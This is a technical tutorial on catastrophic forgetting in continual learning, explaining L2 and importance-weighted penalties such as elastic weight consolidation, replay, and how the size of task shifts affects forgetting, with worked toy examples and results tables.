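# Weight penalties against forgetting in continual learning, their combination with replay, and the effect of task shift size

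## Forgetting, weight penalties and replay

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, or on data whose distribution changes, with little or no access to the earlier data. Artificial neural networks do this badly. A network trained on task A and then on task B usually loses much of its skill at A. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is sudden and severe. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that companies often avoid the problem by retraining the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, which is expensive.

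Two common remedies use fewer resources. A weight penalty discourages training from moving the network's weights (its internal numbers) far from the values that worked for A. Replay keeps a small sample of A's data, or generates imitations of it, and mixes these examples into the training on B.

### How new training overwrites old

A neural network computes its output from an input and a set of adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples, and is zero for a perfect fit and larger for a worse one. Gradient descent calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the loss, then moves the weight a small step that way. It repeats this many thousands of times.

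If a network that has learned task A is then trained only on examples from task B, the training steps depend only on B's loss, so A's loss can rise unchecked. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the damage would be mild because the effects of many small weight changes on older tasks would mostly cancel out. Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 instead found drastic forgetting, even after a little training on the new data.

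Forgetting can occur even in a model with two weights. The model in this example predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Task A has one example, the input (1, 0) with target 1. Task B has one example, the input (1, 1) with target 0. Starting from zero, training on A gives the weights (1, 0). Training on B then lowers both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, until the weights reach (0.5, −0.5) and the prediction on B is 0. The model now fits B exactly, but its prediction on A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

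The weights (1, −1) would have solved both tasks, so the model had the capacity for A and B together, but training on B alone never steered it towards those weights. The same holds for larger networks. Van de Ven and colleagues stress that a network that forgets A when the tasks come in sequence can learn both when the examples are interleaved.

How much A suffers depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its length. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, works this out for models in which only a final linear layer learns. If Δ is the change in the weights during training on B, the rise in A's loss is exactly

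½ ΔᵀΣ_AΔ,

where Σ_A is a matrix recording which input directions task A uses. In the toy model Δ is (−0.5, −0.5), and A uses only the first input, so A's loss rises by ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. The change in w₂ costs A nothing. For deep networks Störk derives a similar formula, with Σ_A replaced by the curvature of A's loss (how steeply it rises away from its minimum) averaged along the path from the old weights to the new.

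### Three objectives and a reference

Write θ_A for the weights at the end of training on A. Training on B can then minimise any of three quantities:

- **New task alone:** L_B(θ)
- **With a weight penalty:** L_B(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_A‖²
- **With replay:** L_B(θ) + L_replay(θ), where L_replay is the loss on stored or generated examples of A

The penalty shown is an L2 penalty, proportional to the squared distance between the current weights and an anchor, here the previous task's weights. The anchor can also be the initial weights or zero. With plain gradient descent, an L2 penalty anchored at zero is equivalent to ordinary weight decay. The penalty strength λ sets how heavily the distance from the anchor counts relative to the new task's loss. An L2 penalty treats all weights alike, while importance-weighted penalties such as elastic weight consolidation penalize changes to some weights more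 than others.

Joint training minimises L_A(θ) + L_B(θ) on all the data at once. Continual learning does not allow this, but joint training is a good upper reference because it uses more information than any method that must learn the tasks in turn. An L2 penalty requires storing one extra copy of the weights, replay requires storing some old examples or a model that can generate them, and joint training requires storing all the data.

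On the toy problem the objectives lead to different places:

| Training on B | Final weights | Prediction on A (target 1) | Prediction on B (target 0) | Loss on A plus loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New task alone | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 0.5 | (0.6, −0.4) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.100 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 2 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.156 |
| Replay of A's example | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

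A mild penalty works better than no penalty, but a strong one is worse than none. Neither reaches the shared solution, because the penalty only shortens the step that training on B would have taken anyway. Replay does reach it, but the example favors replay. A has a single data point, so replaying that point is joint training, whereas a real replay buffer holds only a fraction of the old data.

### Forgetting and intransigence

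The table shows two kinds of failure, which researchers measure separately. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definitions. Let a(k, j) be the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to k.

- **Average accuracy** after task k is the mean of a(k, 1), …, a(k, k).
- **Forgetting** of an earlier task j is the best accuracy the model had on j at any earlier stage, minus a(k, j). The overall figure is the mean over the k − 1 earlier tasks.
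- **Intransigence** on task k is a\*(k) − a(k, k), where a\*(k) is the accuracy on task k of a reference model trained jointly on tasks 1 to k.

Measuring forgetting from the best earlier accuracy on task j, instead of the accuracy just after training on j, makes a difference when training on later tasks improves accuracy on j. Chaudhry and colleagues give an example in which accuracy on the first task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of four tasks. Forgetting is 0.3 by their definition, and 0.2 if measured from 0.7.

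Here are two invented learners on three tasks, one with no penalty and one with a strong penalty. Accuracies are in per cent.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, after task 1 | 95 | | |
| No penalty, after task 2 | 80 | 94 | |
| No penalty, after task 3 | 60 | 85 | 93 |
| Strong penalty, after task 1 | 95 | | |
| Strong penalty, after task 2 | 93 | 80 | |
| Strong penalty, after task 3 | 91 | 79 | 68 |
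| Joint reference a\*(k) | 95 | 96 | 96 |

Both learners finish with an average accuracy of 79.3. The first has forgotten 35 points on task 1 and 9 on task 2, a mean of 22, but its intransigence on task 3 is only 3. The second has a mean forgetting of 2.5 and an intransigence of 28. Average accuracy alone does not show this difference. Scores taken at the end of each task also miss changes during training, including the stability gap, a sharp and often temporary drop in old-task performance just after a switch.

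Theoretical work measures forgetting and intransigence with losses instead of accuracies, which lets the two be added. In *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, Li, Wu and Braverman (2023) study two linear regression tasks that share the same best weights. They define forgetting as the rise in A's loss while the model learns B. Intransigence is the gap between the final loss on B and the lowest possible loss on B, plus any gap left on A after the first stage. The sum of the two equals the total loss minus the lowest achievable total loss, so a penalty helps only if it removes more forgetting than it adds intransigence. In the toy problem, λ = 0.5 cuts forgetting from 0.125 to 0.08 and adds 0.02 of intransigence, a net gain. With λ = 2, forgetting falls to 0.031 but intransigence rises to 0.125, a net loss.

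### Three settings

The difficulty of a sequence of tasks depends heavily on what the model has to work out at test time. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings and illustrates them with MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The paper splits the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, which the model learns one after another.

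In **task-incremental learning**, the model is told at test time which task an image belongs to, so if the task is 0 versus 1, it only has to choose between those two digits. In **domain-incremental learning**, the model isn't told the task, but the possible answers mean the same thing in every task. For example, it says whether a digit is even or odd, whichever pair the digit came from. In **class-incremental learning**, the model must say which of the ten digits it sees, so it has to tell a 1 from a 2 even though the two never appeared in the same task.

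van de Ven and colleagues trained the same kind of network in each setting and report its final accuracy, averaged over all five tasks. The penalty here is elastic weight consolidation. Replay had 100 stored images per digit, out of roughly 6,000.

| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task alone | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| Importance-weighted penalty | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
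| Replay | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |

A model that gets only the most recent pair right scores near 20% in the last column. The penalty looks excellent in the first column and close to useless in the third, so a claim about whether weight penalties work means little unless the setting is known.

### What changes between tasks, and by how much

A task shift is the change in the data from one task to the next. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021) formally distinguish two kinds in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*. In an input shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes while the correct output for any given input, P(y|x), stays the same. In a target shift, P(y|x) changes while the inputs stay the same. Their example of target shift is a recommendation system whose user changes mood and now likes different things.

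*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) gives a good example of input shift, in which a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car trains in one country and then in another. The streets look different, but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same, and one detector could in principle handle both places.

Under target shift, the same input may have a different correct answer in the new task. No single set of weights can then satisfy both tasks, and joint training can only compromise. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) observes that the user may even want the model to forget. In that case, a penalty that holds the model to the old answers does harm.

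Cossu and colleagues call the magnitude of a shift its severity, and define it as the discrepancy between the joint distributions of inputs and outputs before and after. That is general but hard to compute, and most research uses a simpler dial:

- **Rotation angle.** Each task shows the same digits turned a little further. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2025), a replication of a 2017 paper with the same title, uses ten tasks from 0° to 90° in steps of 10°. This is an input shift as long as the angle stays moderate; turned by 180°, a 6 becomes a 9.
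- **Share of pixels permuted.** Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, scramble a central square of each 28 × 28 image. The side of the square runs from 0 (identical tasks) to 28 (everything scrambled), and a side of 14 affects a quarter of the pixels.
- **Angle between input subspaces.** In linear models each task's inputs span certain directions, and the angle between two tasks' directions says how far they overlap. The toy tasks above, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), stand at 45°.
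- **Distance between the tasks' best weights.** Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, use the squared distance ‖w\*_A − w\*_B‖², and describe it as a convenient surrogate, one measure among several possible.

These measures are not equivalent. Tasks can have very different inputs and still share their best weights, in which case the last measure, the distance between the tasks' true weights, is zero. Goldfarb and colleagues criticize the use of this measure for permuted images, where the inputs change but the underlying rule does not.

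A larger shift between tasks does not always cause more forgetting. Evron and colleagues find that after one pass through two tasks, forgetting is greatest at intermediate angles. In the two-weight model, if one set of weights solves both tasks and only B's input direction changes, A's loss after training on B is proportional to cos²φ · sin²φ, where φ is the angle between the tasks' input directions. The loss is zero at 0°, where B presents nothing new, and at 90°, where training on B changes the weights only in directions that A never uses. It peaks at 45°. Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar peak at intermediate shifts in a network with 400 units per layer. Forgetting was worst when the scrambled square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, covering roughly a third to three quarters of the image. In far narrower networks the peak flattened, and fully scrambled tasks caused about as much forgetting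 as half-scrambled ones.

Tasks that cause similar amounts of forgetting can still respond differently to the same treatment. *A Noise Optimum in Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2026) compares digits rotated in 8° steps with fully permuted digits, for which retention was almost identical, at 0.63 and 0.62. Adding some noise improved retention by 0.009 on the rotated digits but did not improve it on the permuted ones. A result obtained by varying one kind of task shift may therefore not carry over to another.

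The central question is whether a weight penalty helps more when the shift is larger. "Help" here means the fall in total loss, or the rise in average accuracy, compared with training on the new task alone. A penalty might help more because a larger shift often moves the weights further, which leaves more forgetting to prevent. But if B's best weights lie further from the anchor, the same penalty also causes more intransigence, and where forgetting shrinks again at the largest shifts, the penalty has less forgetting to prevent.

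## How an L2 penalty holds weights in place

At every training step, an L2 penalty adds a term that pulls the weights back towards the anchor. The stronger the pull, the less the new task can move the weights, but training diverges if the pull is too strong.

### One training step

The penalized objective from the first section, L_B(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_A‖², has the gradient g + λ(θ − θ_A), where g is the gradient of B's own loss at the current weights. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient multiplied by the learning rate η, a small number that sets the length of each step:

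θ_new = θ − ηg − ηλ(θ − θ_A)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

θ_new = (1 − ηλ)θ + ηλθ_A − ηg.

The first two terms are a weighted average of the current weights and the old ones. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the product ηλ is 0.05, so each step moves every weight 5% of the way back to its old value and then adds the ordinary step for task B. *How Do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) describes this averaging as interpolation between current and previous weights.

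The effect builds up over many steps. Let d = θ − θ_A be the distance a weight has moved since the end of task A. Each step multiplies d by (1 − ηλ) and subtracts ηg. Since d starts at zero, after i steps it equals

d = −η Σⱼ (1 − ηλ)^(i−1−j) gⱼ,

where gⱼ is B's gradient at step j, counting from 0 to i − 1. Older gradients count for less. With ηλ = 0.05, a gradient's contribution falls to 36% after 20 further steps and to about 1% after 90. Without a penalty, every gradient keeps its full effect, and a small but steady gradient can carry a weight a long way. With the penalty, a steady gradient g can move a weight no further than g/λ, where pull and gradient cancel.

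### When the pull overshoots

If B's gradient is zero, each step multiplies the weight's distance from its old value by 1 − ηλ. The table shows an example where this distance starts at 1.

| ηλ | Factor per step | Distance after steps 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.13, 0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.25, −0.13, 0.06 |
| 2 | −1 | −1, 1, −1, 1 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | −1.5, 2.25, −3.38, 5.06 |

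When ηλ is above 1, the step overshoots the old value. Above 2, the weight lands further from the old value than it started, and the distance grows without limit. B's own loss lowers the largest stable λ. In a direction where that loss has curvature h, the factor becomes 1 − η(h + λ), so training diverges once η(h + λ) exceeds 2.

Lubana and colleagues looked for this instability in a six-layer image classifier trained on ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their penalties were importance-weighted, so each weight k had its own importance αₖ and its own product ηλαₖ. Training was always stable when every product stayed below 1. As they raised λ, the loss diverged once the products for between 5 and 31 of the 1.2 million weights, depending on the penalty, exceeded 1. Capping the products at 1 made training stable again, which confirms that these few weights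 caused the failure.

They recommend rejecting any setting in which a product exceeds 1. This rule is safe. Divergence starts when a product exceeds 2, but by the time several weights have passed 1, the largest may already have passed 2. One of their own settings exceeded the limit and training still worked. For an equal-weight L2 penalty on Oxford-Flowers, a set of flower photographs, they chose η = 0.003 and λ = 1000 by search, which gives a product of 3. Momentum probably explains this. Their runs added 0.9 of the previous step to each new one, which for a quadratic loss raises the point of divergence from 2 to 3.8.

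Negative importance values also cause problems, because they make the factor larger than 1 and push a weight away from its old value at every step. Synaptic intelligence, a method that scores weights by how much they contributed to reducing earlier losses, can produce such values. Leaving them on 0.1% of the weights destabilized training in most of the runs. Lubana and colleagues found that the method's published code removes negative values, a detail its paper does not discuss.

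### Deeper layers and explicit interpolation

Importance weighting has another drawback. The most important weight in the network limits how large λ can be, and most common importance measures score deeper layers, those closer to the output, much lower than early ones. A λ small enough for the early layers therefore leaves the deeper layers almost free to move. Ramasesh and colleagues had earlier traced most forgetting to those deeper layers.

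Lubana and colleagues fix both problems by splitting the update in two. The network first takes an ordinary gradient step for the new task, θ ← θ − ηg, then explicitly averages the result with θ_A, θ ← (1 − R)θ + Rθ_A. For each weight, R is √α_old / (√α_old + √α_new), where α_old and α_new are the weight's importance to earlier tasks and to the current one. R always lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on η, so the averaging cannot overshoot, and there is no λ to tune.

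The comparison used the task-incremental setting. Each method started from a network pretrained on a related image set and then trained it on each example once. Each table cell gives average accuracy, then average forgetting, in percentage points. Caltech-256 contains photographs of 256 kinds of object.

| | CIFAR-100 | Oxford-Flowers | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task alone | 55.3 / 9.1 | 37.9 / 13.4 | 40.1 / 6.2 |
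| Elastic weight consolidation | 62.5 / 2.1 | 41.3 / 10.6 | 41.9 / 5.6 |
| Equal-weight L2 penalty | 63.9 / 0.2 | 59.5 / 1.2 | 55.1 / 1.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation, explicit interpolation | 63.8 / 0.1 | 60.0 / 1.0 | 56.2 / 1.4 |
| Replay, 500 stored examples | 68.8 / 0.7 | 68.9 / 3.5 | 64.3 / 2.8 |

Lubana and colleagues report that explicit interpolation raised accuracy by 6.2% on average across all their importance measures. But the simple L2 penalty, which they call "Vanilla", already achieves most of that gain, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from protecting all layers evenly. Explicit interpolation also has a practical advantage, since tuning λ is hard when tasks average only 43 updates, as they did on Oxford-Flowers.

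Results were less consistent on a larger network, ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, elastic weight consolidation scored 39.6, about the same as no penalty, and forgot more (33.2 points against 19.3). The authors attribute this to their hyperparameter search, which picked a higher learning rate for the penalized model. Explicit interpolation raised the score to 57.6, but for two other importance measures the ordinary penalty scored about a point higher than interpolation.

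### Where training settles

For linear regression there is an exact formula for the weights that training eventually reaches. Let X hold task B's inputs, one example per row, and let y hold the targets. The objective is ½‖y − Xw‖² + (λ/2)‖w − w_old‖². Setting its gradient to zero gives XᵀXw − Xᵀy + λ(w − w_old) = 0, and therefore

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹(Xᵀy + λw_old).

This is the ordinary fit to the new data when λ is close to zero, and it returns the old weights when λ is very large. Setting w_old to zero gives ridge regression. Van Wieringen and Binder (2020), in *Transfer learning of regression models from a sequence of datasets*, interpret the general case as fitting a correction to the old model's errors on the new data, y − Xw_old. The penalty shrinks this correction rather than the old weights.

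Comparing values of λ between papers requires checking how each paper scales its loss. Li and colleagues divide the squared error by the number of examples, so with 100 examples, a penalty strength of 0.1 in their notation equals a λ of 10 here.

### Some directions move more than others

The matrix XᵀX measures how strongly the new data constrain each direction in weight space. In a direction where its curvature is h, the formula moves the weights by the fraction

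h / (h + λ)

of the way from their old position to the best position for B. If h is nine times λ, they go 90% of the way. If h equals λ, they go half way, and if h is zero they stay put. This explains the toy problem in the first section, where B's only example had a curvature of 2, so that with λ = 0.5 the weights went 80% of the way.

In this example, both weights equal 1 after task A. Task B has four examples with input (1, 0) and target 0, and one example with input (0, 0.5) and target 1. Fitting B alone would give the weights (0, 2), so each weight would move by 1. The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second. With λ = 1, XᵀX + λI has 5 and 1.25 on its diagonal, and Xᵀy + λw_old is (1, 1.5), so the penalized solution is (0.2, 1.2).

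| λ | First weight (old 1, best for B 0) | Second weight (old 1, best for B 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.06 |

With λ = 1, the first weight moves 0.8 and the second only 0.2. If A's loss is quadratic and depends on each weight separately, forgetting grows with the square of the movement. The penalty then leaves 64% of the forgetting caused by the first weight, but only 4% of that caused by the second. It is most effective for weights about which the new data provide little evidence.

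The fraction h/(h + λ) does not depend on task A. If A relied on the first weight and hardly used the second, the penalty would have protected the wrong one. Importance weights address this. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, found that weighting the penalty by Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to each weight, handles varying task similarity far better than penalizing all weights equally.

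A penalty can help even when the tasks do not conflict, because it limits how much the model fits noise. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, study a sequence of noisy regression tasks that all share the same true weights. In each direction, the expected squared error after a new task is the previous error multiplied by (λ/(λ + h))², plus a noise term that shrinks as λ grows. A larger λ therefore lets in less noise from the new data, but it preserves more of the old mistakes along with the old knowledge. With no penalty and fewer examples than weights, the model fits the new noise exactly, and its error never falls below a fixed floor, no matter how many tasks it sees.

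In simulations with 20 tasks, 200 weights and 150 examples per task, the error under a penalty of equal strength on every weight fell as tasks arrived if all tasks drew their inputs from the same distribution, and stayed roughly constant if the input distribution varied between tasks. A penalty with a separate strength for each direction in weight space, computed from the earlier tasks' inputs, approached the accuracy of joint training in both cases.

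Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. In a direction with curvature h, m steps of gradient descent from the old weights cover the fraction 1 − (1 − ηh)^m of the distance. When h is small, this is close to the effect of a penalty with λ = 1/(ηm). With η = 0.01 and 100 steps, λ is 1. In the example above, the second weight would go 22% of the way, compared with 20% under the penalty, and the first would go 98% of the way, compared with 80%. Zhao and colleagues show that the match is exact only if each direction has its own learning rate or its own penalty strength. In an experiment that trains only briefly on each task, the "no penalty" baseline therefore has the effect of a mild penalty.

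### Three anchors

The same algebra holds for any anchor, but the outcome is very different. Suppose the example model has a third weight, which also equals 1 after task A, and whose input is always zero in task B. Suppose too that the three weights started training on A at the random values 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. With λ = 1, training on B until it settles gives:

| Anchor | First weight (h = 4) | Second weight (h = 0.25) | Third weight (h = 0) |
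|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Previous task's weights | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Initial weights | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

An L2 penalty keeps the third weight where task A left it only if it pulls the weights toward their previous values. If it pulls them toward zero, the second weight ends at 0.4, which is worse for both tasks than staying at 1, because the best value is 1 for task A and 2 for task B.

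When the penalty pulls weights toward their previous values, the newly trained weights usually become the anchor after each task, so old knowledge can still fade, but more slowly. Van Wieringen and Binder analyze a simple case in which every data set constrains all directions equally, with curvature 1. Each new data set multiplies the influence of the starting weights by λ/(1 + λ). After five data sets, about 3% of that influence is left with λ = 1, and about 33% with λ = 4.

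**Initial weights.** *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) uses the random starting weights as the anchor, a method called L2 Init. Weights that the current task does not need drift back towards their starting values. This drift is intended to keep the network able to learn new tasks, which is a different problem from remembering old ones. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) also found this anchor more effective than zero for continuing to train an existing image classifier.

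An L2 penalty that pulls weights toward **zero** is ordinary weight decay. In a direction that the new data don't use, B's gradient is zero and nothing opposes the decay, so the weight is multiplied by (1 − ηλ) at every step until the old knowledge stored there is gone. Without a penalty, the weight would not change. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion for a simplified network model in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*. If two tasks use separate features, training on the second without weight decay leaves the first task's features unchanged, but adding weight decay makes them fade.

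How much this matters depends on the length of training. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, an unused weight takes about 100,000 steps to fall to 5% of its value. That is long for a short fine-tuning run, but not for training a large language model from scratch. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, apply this calculation to published training schedules. They estimate that in OLMo-7B, an open language model, the direct contribution of gradients from the first 40% of training had decayed to about zero by the end. For Meta's Llama 3 405B, they estimate the same for the first 10%, assuming a weight decay of 0.1.

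They also tested the effect directly by taking a language model with 124 million weights that had seen a set of benchmark questions 144 times, and continuing to train it on other text with four different strengths of weight decay. The model forgot the questions faster with stronger decay, in roughly a hundred steps at the strongest setting and tens of thousands at the weakest. In every case it forgot faster than the decay calculation predicted, and it forgot even with no weight decay. Overwriting by new data therefore causes much of the forgetting.

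Erosion can also be useful. In *Learning to Forget*, Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026) trained a classifier on a stream of character images and shuffled all the labels every 2,500 steps. Average accuracy on the incoming images was 26% without weight decay and 80% with a well-chosen decay on the final layer only. Erosion helps in this test because each shuffle makes the old answers wrong, and the score counts only the current labels.

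Many training setups use weight decay by default, and a researcher may add a penalty towards the old weights on top of it. If the penalty has strength λ and the decay towards zero has strength δ, a weight that the new task doesn't use settles at λ/(λ + δ) of its old value under plain gradient descent. When δ is a tenth of λ, that is 91%. If the penalty's anchor moves to the current weights after every task, the shrinkage compounds, and a weight that stays unused has 39% of its original value after ten tasks.

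The label "L2" is not very informative, because the anchors have such different effects. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024), in *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory*, use "L2 Regularization" for a penalty that stands in for the earlier tasks, while Kumar and colleagues use "L2" for a penalty that pulls weights towards zero.

| Paper | Name for the penalty | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
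| McAlister and colleagues | L2 Regularization | Weights from earlier tasks |
| Lubana and colleagues | Vanilla | Previous task's weights |
| Zhao and colleagues | Continual ridge regression | Previous task's weights |
| van Wieringen and Binder | Targeted ridge | Previous estimate |
| Kumar and colleagues | L2 Init | Initial weights |
| Kumar and colleagues | L2 | Zero |
| Bordt and colleagues | Weight decay | Zero |

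The loss formula shows the anchor, which is the point the penalty pulls the weights toward. If the formula subtracts values from the weights before squaring, those values are the anchor, and if it squares the weights themselves, the anchor is zero.

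## Penalties that weight parameters by importance

An importance-weighted penalty, unlike an L2 penalty, takes account of task A by giving each weight its own strength:

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²

Here Fᵢ is the importance of weight i to task A. Setting every Fᵢ to 1 gives the L2 penalty again.

In the previous section's two-weight example, both weights equal 1 after task A. Task B's loss is lowest when the weights are 0 and 2, and its curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.25 for the second. Suppose A's loss also has curvature 4 for the first weight, but only 0.05 for the second.

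| Training on B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (0, 2) | 2.03 | 0 | 2.03 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 1 | (0.2, 1.2) | 1.28 | 0.16 | 1.44 |
| L2 penalty, λ = 4 (close to the best) | (0.5, 1.06) | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| Importance-weighted, F = A's curvature, λ = 1 | (0.5, 1.83) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.02 |

The tasks conflict over the first weight, so even joint training cannot get the total below 1.02. An L2 penalty strong enough to protect the first weight also keeps the second near 1, although task A hardly depends on it. The importance-weighted penalty lets the second weight move most of the way to 2. It matches joint training in this example because A's loss is quadratic, its weights do not interact, and the importance values equal its true curvature. Real networks don't meet these conditions, and the methods below differ mainly in how they estimate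 Fᵢ.

### Deriving elastic weight consolidation

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC). A large network has many weight settings that perform equally well on task B, so one of them probably lies close to θ_A, and the penalty is meant to steer training towards it. The formula comes from treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data.

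Bayes' rule gives the probability of the weights after both tasks:

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − constant

The term log p(B | θ) is minus the loss on B. The term log p(θ | A) is the log of the posterior after A, which describes how probable each setting of the weights is given A's data and now acts as the prior for B. This term contains everything A's data can contribute, so storing it exactly would make the old data unnecessary.

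No one can store an exact copy for a neural network, so EWC approximates it with a Gaussian, a bell curve centered on θ_A. Training on A ended at a minimum, where the slope is zero, so close to θ_A the leading term is the curvature:

−log p(θ | A) ≈ ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀH(θ − θ_A) + constant

H is the matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian. If the model predicts A's labels almost perfectly, H is approximately N_A·F, where N_A is the number of examples in A and F is the Fisher information matrix. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (Huszár, 2017) explains this step more fully than the original paper. Computing F requires only first derivatives, and its diagonal entries are never negative, which rules out the instability that negative importance values cause.

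Even F is far too large to store, since it has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, so it ignores interactions between weights. It then replaces N_A with a penalty strength λ that the user tunes, which gives the formula at the top of the section.

The Bayesian derivation sets λ to N_A if the loss on B is a sum over examples, and to N_A/N_B if it is an average over B's N_B examples. One reason to tune λ anyway is that the Gaussian tends to be too narrow when data are limited, as Huszár notes.

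Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked the diagonal approximation by training a network on one Atari game and then adding random noise to its weights. The score dropped less when the noise was smaller on weights with high Fisher values than when it was uniform, so the diagonal carries information about importance. Noise added only in directions that, according to the Fisher estimate, have no effect on the output should have been harmless, but it lowered the score as much as the noise shaped by the Fisher values. They concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights.

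### Fisher information in a one-weight model

A weight's Fisher information, Fᵢ, measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. It is the squared derivative of a label's log probability with respect to the weight, averaged over inputs from task A and labels drawn from the model's own predictions for those inputs.

Consider a logistic model with a single weight w, which predicts label 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). The derivative of the log probability is x(1 − p) for label 1 and −xp for label 0. The model gives these labels probabilities p and 1 − p, so the average square is

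p·x²(1 − p)² + (1 − p)·x²p² = x²p(1 − p).

This is exactly the second derivative of the loss, which is why the Fisher information can stand in for curvature. Many implementations skip the random draw and use the true label. The result is called the empirical Fisher, and for an example with label 1 it equals x²(1 − p)². With w = 2 and three inputs that all have label 1, the two versions give:

| Input x | Predicted probability of label 1 | Fisher information | Empirical Fisher |
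|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.022 | 0.00006 |

The input x = 3 contributes almost nothing to the empirical Fisher because the model already predicts its label with near certainty. A wrong label can make an example's contribution much larger. With the label 0, x = 1 would contribute 0.776, about 55 times as much as with the label 1.

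*Affect and Effect* (2026), a study of importance-weighted penalties on brain recordings, cites van de Ven's observation that most studies do not describe how they compute the Fisher information. Published values of λ are therefore hard to compare.

### Three or more tasks

For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for each earlier task, each with its own anchor. Huszár showed that this counts the earliest tasks more than once.

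Suppose a model has one weight, every task's loss has curvature 1, and the best values are 0 for task A, 3 for B and 6 for C. Joint training would give the mean, 3. In sequential training, A gives 0, and B with a penalty of strength 1 anchored there gives 1.5. If training on C uses two such penalties, anchored at 0 and 1.5, the weight settles at (6 + 0 + 1.5)/3 = 2.5. The anchor at 1.5 already includes the pull towards A's solution, so A is counted twice. A's best value gets half of the total influence, and B's gets only a sixth.

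Huszár's correction keeps one penalty, anchored at the latest weights, and adds up the importance values:

½ Σᵢ (λ_A F_A,ᵢ + λ_B F_B,ᵢ)(θᵢ − θ_B,ᵢ)²

In the example, this penalty has strength 2 and anchor 1.5, so the weight settles at (6 + 2 × 1.5)/3 = 3, the same as in joint training. The penalty also needs only one anchor and one set of importance values, however many tasks there are. Huszár adds that tuning a separate λ for each task can compensate for the bias, so it may never show up in experiments.

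### Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses

EWC computes importance in a separate pass over A's data once training has finished. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, collect it during training instead. At each step, the gradient for a weight multiplied by the change in that weight is roughly the weight's contribution to the change in loss. Adding these up over a task, with a minus sign, gives the total fall in loss due to weight k:

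ωₖ = −Σₜ gₖ(t) · Δθₖ(t)

The importance of the weight is then

Ωₖ = Σ_tasks ωₖ / (Dₖ² + ξ),

where Dₖ is the distance the weight moved during the task and ξ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The penalty is c Σₖ Ωₖ(θₖ − θ_old,ₖ)².

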